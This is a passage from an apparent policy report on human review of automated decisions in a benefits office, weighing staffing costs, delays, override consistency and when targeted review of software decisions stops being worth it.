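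A fairer test would be to choose at random which offices take the course first and compare them with those still waiting. This would need little staff time, since training all 19 caseworkers in the benefits office would take 380 hours, two-thirds of their combined hours for one week. Training can't give staff powers or time they lack, so it suits offices whose staff already have both.

### The case against redesign

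An AI system can improve results without a redesign of staff jobs. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a risk score alongside the usual records directed more foster placements and services to the children at highest risk, and later referrals for maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. But these supervisors already had the records and made the final decision, so the score added information to a job that needed little redesign. The result is therefore weak evidence about jobs in which the software decides.

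Cost is a more serious objection. The full set of proposals adds about 30 hours a week to the benefits office's 450.

| Addition | Hours a week |
|---|---:|
| Routine claims by hand | 17.5 |
| Reasons for overrides | 2.5 |
| Rule changes and handover checks | 4 |
| Staff time for design and procurement (assumed) | 6 |
| Total | 30 |

The office would then need 20 caseworkers, and its review officer would have to work nearly four days a week instead of two. Compared with an office of 15, the five extra caseworkers would cost £4,500 a week at £30 an hour, or £4.50 for every claim received. If reviewers corrected 14 errors a week and the extra posts brought no other benefit, the average error would have to do about £320 of harm to justify the cost. Wrong refusals exceed that figure on the earlier assumption of £600, but small payment errors don't. Shorter waits would add to the benefit, but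 a finance director may reasonably ask for evidence that the errors are as harmful as the office assumes.

Redesign can also slow the service down. Refusals that used to go out within minutes would have to wait for an officer, even those the officer went on to confirm. In Peru, a sanctions case expires if the agency doesn't finish it within nine months, or twelve with an extension, so an extra check could let a polluter escape a fine.

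Wider powers to override may bring back inconsistent decisions, which is the Australian government's main argument against them in home care. The log makes this discretion much easier to defend, because the office can use it to compare caseworkers who review similar cases. If one changes 30% of results and another 5%, a manager can have both sets reassessed.

The objection most likely to grow stronger is that the software may come to outperform its reviewers, who could then make results worse by rejecting good advice, as some of the Los Angeles caseworkers did. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 2% of the correct decisions they see, and the targeting still puts half of all errors in the 70 files they open.

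| Software's error rate | Errors corrected a week | New errors | Net gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 15.8 | 1.1 | 14.7 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.4% | 1.3 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.2% | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.8 |

Targeted review does more harm than good when the error rate is below about 0.4%. The office should therefore decide in advance what evidence would justify ending it, and keep about ten random reviews a week, which take 3.5 hours, to collect that evidence. If targeted review ended, caseworkers would handle only complex claims and random reviews, and the office would need 18 of them instead of 19.
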